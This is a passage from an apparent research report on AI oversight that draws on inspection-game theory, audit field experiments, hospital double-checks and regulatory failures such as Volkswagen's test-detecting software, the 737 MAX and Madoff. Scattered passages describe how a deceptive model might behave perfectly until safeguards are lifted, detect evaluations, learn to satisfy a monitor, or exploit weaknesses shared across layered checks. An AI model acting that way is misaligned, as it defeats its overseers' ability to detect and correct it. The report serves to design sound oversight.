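This is zero or less when *q* is at least *g* / (*d*(*g* + *F*)), which is the lowest inspection rate that deters. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the same threshold in different symbols. Because *q* cannot exceed 1, no inspection rate deters if *d* is below *g* / (*g* + *F*).

For example, let the gain be $100,000 and the penalty $400,000. An inspector who catches half the violations he looks at needs to inspect 40% of cases to deter someone who cares only about money. If he catches only a quarter, he needs to inspect 80%. If he catches 10%, that person will break the rule even if he inspects every case. A larger penalty can make up for a weak inspection, but it must be at least nine times the gain when *d* is 10%, and 99 times when *d* is 1%.

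The timing of checks also matters. *Timely inspection and deterrence* concerns games with a "critical time", within which an inspector must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. A yearly audit may be soon enough to deter an embezzler who faces prison, but it is of little use against an AI agent that can do its damage in minutes and has nothing to lose afterwards.

It isn't obvious what could serve as *F* for an AI system. People fear prison, disgrace and loss of income. A developer can shut a model down, retrain it or take away its permissions, but these actions penalize the model only if they frustrate its goals. Retraining would deter a model that aimed to preserve its current goals, and shutdown would deter one that needed to keep running to achieve something. Neither would deter a model whose only goal was to complete its current task. For such a model *F* is zero,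 so the formula requires inspecting every act and never missing a violation. The model that is easiest to deter is therefore one with long-term goals of its own, which developers are unlikely to choose to build.

A developer might instead offer rewards for compliance. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a similar proposal to pay people who have no criminal record. But a reward, like a penalty, works only on a model that wants something the developer can give or withhold. Until developers know more about what models want, it seems safer to design AI safeguards to block harmful acts than to rely on deterrence. Deterrence still works on the companies that build and use AI, since a company can lose money and its directors can lose their jobs.

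Another result from the inspection game makes a clean record hard to interpret. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a model in which an inspection costs the inspector *k* and a successful catch earns him *r*. In the standard equilibrium, the share of people who commit crimes is *k*/*r* whatever the penalty, and a heavier penalty only reduces how often inspectors inspect. If an inspection costs $1 and a catch earns $20, the crime rate settles at 5%. If crime were rarer than that, inspections would lose money, inspectors would stop making them, and crime would return.

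Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations partly restore the case for heavy penalties, which tended to eliminate crime in finite populations where people copy whoever is doing better. But when inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty stopped mattering and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. Populations in which crime began below the *k*/*r* threshold ended up with only criminals. It is doubtful how closely this model resembles a company's security team, but it does describe a plausible danger, that overseers will stop checking because people have behaved well for a while.

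One remedy is for the inspector to announce a strategy and commit to it in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses this approach. In a game with a limited number of inspections, von Stengel finds that an inspector who commits this way can keep the other party acting legally while inspections remain.

Perhaps the best theoretical argument for making a check permanent is that an overseer who is free to decide each year will be tempted to stop after several quiet years, and a standing rule removes that temptation. If a rule instead lifts the check after a fixed period of good conduct, a patient wrongdoer knows how long to wait. For example, if a company promised to remove a model's safeguards after twelve months without an incident, a deceptive model would have a strong reason to behave perfectly until then. But a standing rule cannot help if *d* is too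 low for any inspection rate to deter wrongdoing.

### Layers that fail together

A developer who can't raise the detection probability of one safeguard may add more safeguards. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful acts. If they fail independently, all three miss the same act 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, which is 0.1%. But if a shared fault defeats all three at once in 5% of cases, they miss 5% plus 0.1% of the other 95%, or about 5.1% of harmful acts, which is about fifty times as many.

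It makes little difference if each layer's 10% already includes the shared fault. Engineers handle that case with the beta-factor model, one of several covered in Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Here it is one half, so the three layers together still miss just over 5%.

Adding more layers of the same kind barely helps. In the example of the $10 billion loss, a fourth layer that missed 10% of ordinary cases and all of the shared-fault cases would be worth about $855 a year. A layer that caught half of the shared-fault cases and nothing else would be worth $25,000. So a fairly poor safeguard can be worth more than a good one if it fails for different reasons from the existing layers.

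Dung and Mai draw the same lesson about methods for training models to behave well. They assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The three cheapest, which include training on human ratings and on ratings by another AI, shared almost all their weaknesses. The assessment was exploratory and relied on judgment rather than measurement. If it is roughly right, a developer gains less than one might expect from using several of these techniques together. Dung and Mai did not assess monitoring, but they consider it a promising addition because it differs so much from the techniques they compared.

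Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence. In the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification for a missile-defence system, without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the agents shared.

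Redundancy still removed about two-thirds of the failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures dropped from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one, so a calculation that assumed independence would have been more than a hundred times too low.

The faults in these programs were accidental, whereas a misaligned model might search for a weakness that all the layers share. Multiplying together miss rates from tests on accidental errors therefore doesn't reliably show how often such a model would get past every layer. Rost argued that a wide capability gap could itself be the shared weakness, though it matters less for layers such as withholding a password or having the bank enforce a spending limit.

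Extra layers can do harm. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security. One fault could disable several guards, each guard might leave the work to the others, and people who felt safer might take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation of a generic system can't show how often this happens at real sites, but it gives a developer a reason to count such effects under *h*.

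### Frey's objection

The economist Bruno Frey objects that suspicion may produce the behaviour it guards against. In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (2002), he argues that laws written to stop knaves can destroy everyone else's goodwill. He still thinks a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, while conveying trust in citizens and politicians.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, explain how control might *crowd out* people's own motives. People who feel controlled let the control replace their motives, and people who feel that nobody recognises their good motives stop acting on them. An intervention that people experience as supportive can strengthen those motives instead. Taking part in the decision helps, while close contact between the controller and the controlled makes the damage worse. The damage may also spread to areas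 where there is no control.

Their main evidence comes from taxes in the Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. After adjusting for the frequency of audits, the size of fines and several other factors, they found that people in cantons with strong direct democracy concealed a smaller share of their income, 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons. In cantons governed mainly through representatives, the share was about four points above average. Neither audits nor fines had a statistically significant effect.

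This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that checks crowd out honesty. Cantons with more referendums may differ in other ways that the analysis missed, and the comparison is between more and less participation, not between checks and no checks. Referendums are also a check on politicians. Experiments give more direct evidence on crowding out. Bohnet, Frey and a colleague found that a medium chance of enforcement made people less trustworthy, while a low chance made them more trustworthy. *Federalist 57* takes the opposite view, that precautions help keep rulers virtuous. Both effects may well be real in different settings.

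Crowding out matters most when a check is weak. If a check catches half of all harmful acts, it does more harm than good only if it more than doubles the number of attempts. If it catches 1%, an increase in attempts of just over 1% is enough. A capability gap therefore makes Frey's objection more serious, if the objection applies to AI at all.

The psychological version may not apply to models, because it depends on self-esteem and a sense of autonomy, and it isn't clear that models have anything equivalent. A log also can't offend a model that never learns about it. Training is a more concrete way for checks to produce a similar result. If a developer rewards a model whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong, the model may learn to satisfy the monitor rather than to behave well. Dung and Mai worry that combining training with methods that alter a model's internal representations might teach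 the model to deceive more effectively. The harm in such cases comes from using the results of a check as a training signal, so a developer can avoid much of it by keeping some monitors out of training.

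## Experiments and field studies of checks on people

It is hard to measure whether a check works because people hide the misconduct it is meant to find. If auditors uncover more theft this year than last, the cause may be more theft or better auditing. The best studies therefore choose at random who faces the check and measure misconduct separately from the check.

### Audits of village roads and town halls

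Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. In each village, an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken's staff told 283 villages, in randomly selected subdistricts, that auditors would certainly come.

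Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much material goes missing when nobody steals any.

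In villages with the usual 4% risk of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold, but it is significant when smaller works such as culverts are included. One adjustment to the road figures reduces the difference to 4.8 percentage points. Olken's overall estimate is a reduction of about eight percentage points, or roughly 30% of the missing money. Villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit caused the reduction.

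Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors reported at least one fault in 90% of the villages, but most faults were procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and would not have supported a prosecution. So, in the terms of the inspection game, Olken had raised the inspection rate to 100%, but the chance that an inspection would lead to a penalty remained much lower. Penalties seem to have mattered, because Olken estimates that only about 6% went missing in audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

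Officials may also have switched to a kind of corruption that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, a large increase given that only 30% of households surveyed had such work. Olken thinks nepotism is the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out that officials who expected an audit hired relatives because they could rely on them.

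Brazil's audits give some evidence of how much an audit reduces corruption after the auditors leave. Since 2003 the federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors for a week or two to examine how they spend federal money. The lottery sometimes picks the same municipality again, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could compare municipalities on a repeat audit with others on their first. Those audited before had about 8% less corruption.

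The Brazilian effect is smaller than the Indonesian one, but the two studies measure different things. Every municipality in the Brazilian comparison faced the audit lottery, so the 8% is the effect of a past audit, not of the threat of one. An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues describe, is closer to Olken's. The audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

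The Brazilian mayors seem to have responded mainly to the risk of punishment. Avis and colleagues found that an earlier audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, about 20% more likely. In their model, fear of such legal action accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, although that figure depends on the model's assumptions. The audits had no detectable effect on mere mismanagement, such as badly stored food. News of punishment also spread through local media. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

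One weakness of this study is that it measures corruption by what the auditors found, so a mayor who had learned to hide corruption would look honest. Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had learned to do this and found no support for it. The benefit seems to have been limited to some of the people involved. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats in the same audit programme and found short-run improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

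In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect faded in later rounds. Avis and colleagues point out that politicians there could anticipate the audits, whereas Brazilian mayors could not. That may explain why the results differed, but the two places are also unalike in many other ways.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Under the ordinary system, the factory picks and pays the auditor. Auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, cannot audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report.

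*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system produced largely worthless reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places and found that 29% of the auditors' readings had falsely put the factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than much lower readings.

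The researchers and the state regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and put a random half of them under a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'.

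False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group than in the comparison group. The dirtiest factories, which face the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

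Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the terms used for AI, a firm's disposition was presumably the same at both kinds of factory, and only the checks and incentives differed. Anyone who saw such a firm only under the new system would have overestimated its honesty.

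The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, paying auditors a fixed fee from a central fund achieves little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor.

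Enron's auditor had a similar conflict of interest, and so does anyone whom an AI company chooses and pays to evaluate its models. The Gujarat result shows that qualifications, term limits and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep such evaluators honest, though it doesn't show that they are dishonest. It also shows that a developer can remove much of the conflict by letting someone else choose and pay them.

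### Independent and primed second checks

A second person can check someone's work in two ways. Suppose a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 8 kilograms, and one nurse calculates the dose and another checks it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works from the doctor's order without knowing the first nurse's answer, gets 120 milligrams, and only then compares answers. In a *primed* check, the first nurse says, "I make it 210, do you agree?" The second nurse may still notice the swapped digits, but has a wrong number in mind and a colleague waiting for them to agree.

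Hospitals have required double-checks of children's medicines for decades. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked identified errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records.

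The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed one for about 94% of them. Only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the required total, were independent. Another 3,296 were primed, and the remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

When the hospital required a double-check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks conferred no benefit, which slightly overstates their results. Nurses rarely skipped the check, so there were few unchecked doses to compare with, and the results are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The study also can't show how well independent checks work, because it included only 36 of them. It does show that a hospital can spend a great deal of time on a rule without getting the check it intended.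 Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Double-checks seem to work better when nurses choose to make them. When the hospital left the decision to nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for. But they also asked for checks more often when they were not multitasking, and focusing on one task could reduce errors by itself.

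Other research leaves the value of double-checking open. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) used simulated patients and found that double-checking identified more errors than single-checking. This suggests that a second person can help when the check is carried out, at least in a simulation.

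A check can also fail even when people carry it out. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were already present when nurses double-checked the drug, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and had not noticed the error. Such misses are perhaps unsurprising under the pressure of a resuscitation, but that is also when a wrong dose may do the most damage.

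Nurses often have understandable reasons for cutting a check short. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing hospital staff, found that staff used primed checks to get the two required signatures when they were short of time and people. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The habit is hard to break because an unchanged dose usually is still right.

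*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and how hospitals have tried to get them done. Training doesn't always work. After a Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure, the share of dose calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't want to interrupt one. An American children's hospital did much better by building the check into the pause that staff already take before a procedure. Two people then verified the programming of drug pumps in 90% of cases, up from none, and caught four errors before the drugs reached a patient.

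Developers can make the same mistake with AI by showing a second model the first model's answer and asking whether it is right, which primes the second model. The check is more independent if they give the second model only the original task and compare the answers afterwards. This takes more compute and doesn't help with flaws that both models share.

### The hidden costs of control

The best-known experimental support for Frey's objection that control can destroy goodwill comes from a game. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired up students in Switzerland as agents and principals. The agent received 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal gained two points for every point the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could require the agent to give up a small minimum or leave the choice free.

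Imposing a minimum often led agents to give less on average, even though a purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when forced. When the principal could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of about 23 if the principal left them free and about 17.5 if the principal imposed the minimum. Many agents apparently took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less in return. When the minimum was 20 points, however, this loss no longer outweighed the gain from forcing selfish agents to give something.

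Later experiments suggest the effect is real but usually smaller. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. The hidden costs were mostly slight, and principals who imposed the minimum earned at least as much as those who did not. The original result is therefore a poor basis for predicting that a check will do more harm than good.

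The game also differs from most of the checks in this report. The minimum was more like a limit on someone's permissions than an audit, since it did not detect anything and the agents did nothing wrong by keeping their points. A principal also chose whether to impose it on one particular agent, who could naturally take it as a sign of distrust. A rule that applies to every pilot or nurse gives each of them much less reason to feel distrusted, so it may cause less resentment, though Falk and Kosfeld did not test this.

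The field experiments allow a rough comparison between the misconduct that checks deter and the goodwill they destroy. If the audits in Indonesia or the new system in Gujarat destroyed any goodwill, the loss was smaller than the gain, because misconduct fell overall. But both places had plenty of misconduct to deter. Among people who would have behaved well anyway, there is little misconduct to deter and more goodwill to lose, so the balance could be worse. These experiments can't rule that out, which matters for any argument about people who have earned trust.

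### How trusted and how capable the people were

Almost everyone in the field studies held a formal position of trust. Villagers had elected the road-building teams, voters had elected the mayors, the regulator had certified the auditors in Gujarat, and hospitals already allowed the nurses to give drugs to children. But none of these people had gone through anything like the vetting and continuous observation of the Air Force's nuclear personnel, and much of their behaviour did not justify the trust they had. The studies therefore support checks on people who behave worse than their credentials suggest. We can learn much less from them about what a check adds once there is good evidence that a person is honest.

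Brazil's second-term mayors are a little closer to people who have earned trust, since voters had seen them govern and reelected them. Avis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between first-term and second-term mayors in how much an earlier audit reduced corruption. They also cite earlier research by Ferraz and Finan in which second-term mayors were much more corrupt than first-term ones. This is probably because second-term mayors cannot run again and so have less to lose. A good record therefore does not prove good character, because some of the good conduct in the first term may have been a response to the coming election.

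Unlike the checks on officials, which are meant to catch theft, the nurses' checks are meant to catch honest mistakes. Trust can weaken these checks. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the colleagues involved, and less likely to confirm a patient's identity when they knew the patient. Junior nurses sometimes hesitated to ask senior ones for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. If overseers of AI behave this way, they will check a model less carefully once it has a long record of good work, even if the company's rules never change.

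None of these studies tests overseers checking someone far more capable than themselves. The second nurse has much the same training as the first, and the engineers who measured pollution in Gujarat knew at least as much about it as the auditors did. Ordinary Indonesian villagers were perhaps the weakest overseers studied. Olken sent out hundreds of invitations per village to the meetings where officials had to account for the road money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed.

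But the villagers' problem does not seem to have been ignorance. The invitations substantially reduced missing wages but not missing materials, even though Olken found that villagers' suspicions tracked overcharging for materials better than missing wages. This is probably because workers came to the meetings to claim their own pay, while nobody had as much to gain from complaining about missing materials. So even this case is better evidence about overseers' motives than about their abilities.

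The evidence suggests that checks change people's behaviour when they are independent, when someone carries them out, and when consequences follow. The evidence is stronger for audits than for second-person checks, where too few studies have tested real independence. An AI safeguard that lacks these features may well fail even when the model is no more capable than its overseers. A developer can supply these features, but experiments on people of roughly equal ability can't show whether they would still be enough once the model is much more capable than its overseers.

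## Cases in which the overseers knew less than those they oversaw

Regulators often know far less about what they are checking than the companies do. A car maker knows its engine software better than its regulator does, and a bank knows more about its borrowers. Records of such checks show what can happen when the checked party has the advantage, although that advantage is mostly in information.

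### Volkswagen's emissions tests

In the United States, a car maker may not sell a model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified that it meets emissions limits. The EPA relied on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. For model years 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect this test.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, the car speeds up and slows down on rollers while nobody turns the wheel, which seldom happens for long on a road. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and weakened them the rest of the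 time. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Regulators saw the emissions test results but not how Volkswagen's software produced them, while Volkswagen knew exactly what the test involved. This resembles evaluation awareness in AI models, except that Volkswagen deliberately programmed its software to recognize the test.

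The deception lasted about six years. Its discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens, on the road as well as in the laboratory. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates this work to 2014. The results led the EPA and its Californian counterpart, CARB, to investigate. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. The regulators then refused to certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

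Even then the regulators did not know the full extent of the problem. In early November the EPA accused the company of fitting similar software to certain larger diesels from 2014 to 2016. Later that month, company officials told the agency that the problem extended to all their 3.0-litre diesels (EPA, *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected*, 2015).

Nobody had to understand the software to expose it. The university researchers only had to measure the exhaust in conditions that the software did not identify as a test, and the regulators to withhold a certificate. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA afterwards added tests designed to find such devices. But Volkswagen's software used only a few crude cues to detect a test, and software that could also detect measuring equipment attached to the car might have passed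 the road test too.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, delegates much of the certification of a new airliner to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing pays these *authorized representatives*, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this worked for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

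The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

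In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. That year an authorized representative also raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing did not properly address them, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

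The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. The FAA's ignorance explains only part of the failure, because the agency knew about the redesigned MCAS after the first crash and let the aircraft fly for another four and a half months.

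Boeing's representatives understood the aircraft but depended on Boeing, while the FAA's officials were independent but often lacked the information. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The auditors in Gujarat had much the same conflict of interest, because factories chose and paid them. Expertise within the FAA did not always help. The committee describes cases, some involving other Boeing aircraft, in which FAA managers sided with the company against their own technical experts.

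Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee largely accepts this and treats it as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. For example, they did not require Boeing to report the ten-second test. An overseer who knows less than the party it checks also finds it harder to write rules about what that party must disclose.

### Madoff's missing trades

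Bernard Madoff told investors that he was trading shares and options with their money, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, in which withdrawals are paid out of other investors' deposits. Reuters put its size at $65 billion in *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009). The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008, carried out three examinations and two investigations, and missed the fraud every time.

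The SEC's staff could not see whether Madoff's trades were real, and they never verified them through an independent third party. In 1992 they wanted records held by the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who owns shares, but they got them from Madoff instead. Kotz believes there is an excellent chance that going directly to the Depository Trust Company would have exposed the fraud that year.

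In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them. One team drafted a letter asking a securities industry body for trading data but didn't send it because it thought the data would take too long to review. In the other examination, a manager wrote to a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades. It replied that his account had seen no transactions in the period in question. The manager didn't follow this up, and the examiners testified that nobody had shown them the reply.

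Lack of expertise was part of the problem. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that the SEC staff on some cases were junior people who did not understand options trading or Ponzi schemes. But outsiders had worked out what was going on. A complaint sent in 2005, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. Employees of another firm had concluded from public information that Madoff couldn't be trading options in the volumes he claimed, because no exchange handled enough of them.

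The SEC missed Madoff's fraud, which ended only when he confessed, for at least sixteen years after the first complaint. Examiners caught him in contradictions, but they then asked him to explain and accepted answers that Kotz calls seemingly implausible. Asking a third party whether a trade took place requires almost no knowledge of options. The case is therefore poor evidence that a capability gap makes checks useless, and better evidence that overseers who lack confidence in their own understanding may rely on the party they are supposed to be checking.

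### Banks that estimated their own risks

Scandals are a weak basis for general conclusions, but one large study measured what happened when regulators relied on companies that knew more than they did. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Rules called Basel II, introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold against the loan.

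*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied these estimates in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach, but they made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve each set of models, and a bank had to have used its models internally for at least three years. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors could not easily tell whether the estimates were too low.

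Because the approvals came gradually, a firm could have one loan from a bank already under the new rules and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default, but a low estimate saved capital only at the first bank. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

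The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. Loans under the new rules had an average estimated default probability of 1.8%, but 2.1% to 3.0% defaulted each year. The same banks' other loans had an average estimate of 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% defaulted. On a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

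Banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, since they charged higher interest on them, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. They also underestimated risk most when they had most to gain, for example when they were short of capital. But estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new rules, and the problem was worst in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. They say that other interpretations are possible and that the study is not about outright fraud, so supervisors who looked for lies might have found none.

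A supervisor might even have found the models under the new rules reassuring, because they were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, although their estimates were too low overall. Economists found this underestimation in every year of the study by comparing the estimates with defaults in the central bank's own loan records. It was smaller for firms with an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could check the bank's estimate against the rating, but only 0.1% of the firms had one, so this result is weak evidence.

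Economists disagree about the remedy. Colliard (2015) recommends penalising banks that report low risks and then suffer abnormal losses, and argues that limits which ignore risk are counterproductive. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) instead argues for simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. Colliard's penalty is attractive because a supervisor can apply it without understanding the bank's model. But it comes after the loss, and he accepts that it needs changing when the uncertainty concerns rare, extreme losses. For an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, a simple limit set in advance seems safer, even though it will sometimes restrict harmless activity.

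### Why soldiers usually obey

Armies pose a different problem for their overseers, because soldiers could overpower the civilians who command them. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asks how a country can have a military strong enough to be useful that still accepts civilian orders. Many countries have failed at this. In Myanmar in 2021, for example, the army detained the elected leaders. But the US military has never overthrown the government. If outside checks were the main reason, they would be an encouraging precedent for controlling a more powerful AI system.

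Feaver's later book, *Armed Servants* (2003), gives outside checks a large role. Feaver treats civilian leaders as employers who cannot be sure what their employees are doing. Soldiers can "work", meaning do what the civilians want, or "shirk", depending on whether they expect the civilians to catch and punish shirking. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that civilians monitor less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome. Feaver's model is close to the inspection game, in which obedience depends on the chance of detection and the penalty.

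Civilian leaders do not always punish insubordinate generals. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two clearly insubordinate American generals. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell undermined President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but Clinton kept him and accepted a compromise.

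Truman's success also shows the limit of explaining obedience by the threat of punishment. He had no force of his own to remove MacArthur. The dismissal worked because MacArthur's successor took over, the staff followed the new commander, and MacArthur went home. The threat of punishment can explain why one general obeys if everyone else is expected to obey, but not why the whole army does, because the army would have to enforce the punishment.

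Civilians can control soldiers partly because armed forces are divided. A coup needs many units to move together, and plotters can't be sure that others will join them. In Spain in February 1981, officers seized parliament and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia, but most commanders did not follow, and the coup collapsed within a day. Some governments keep several armed forces so that one can resist another. Division makes a revolt riskier, but it protects civilians only if some soldiers would take their side or at least stay in barracks.

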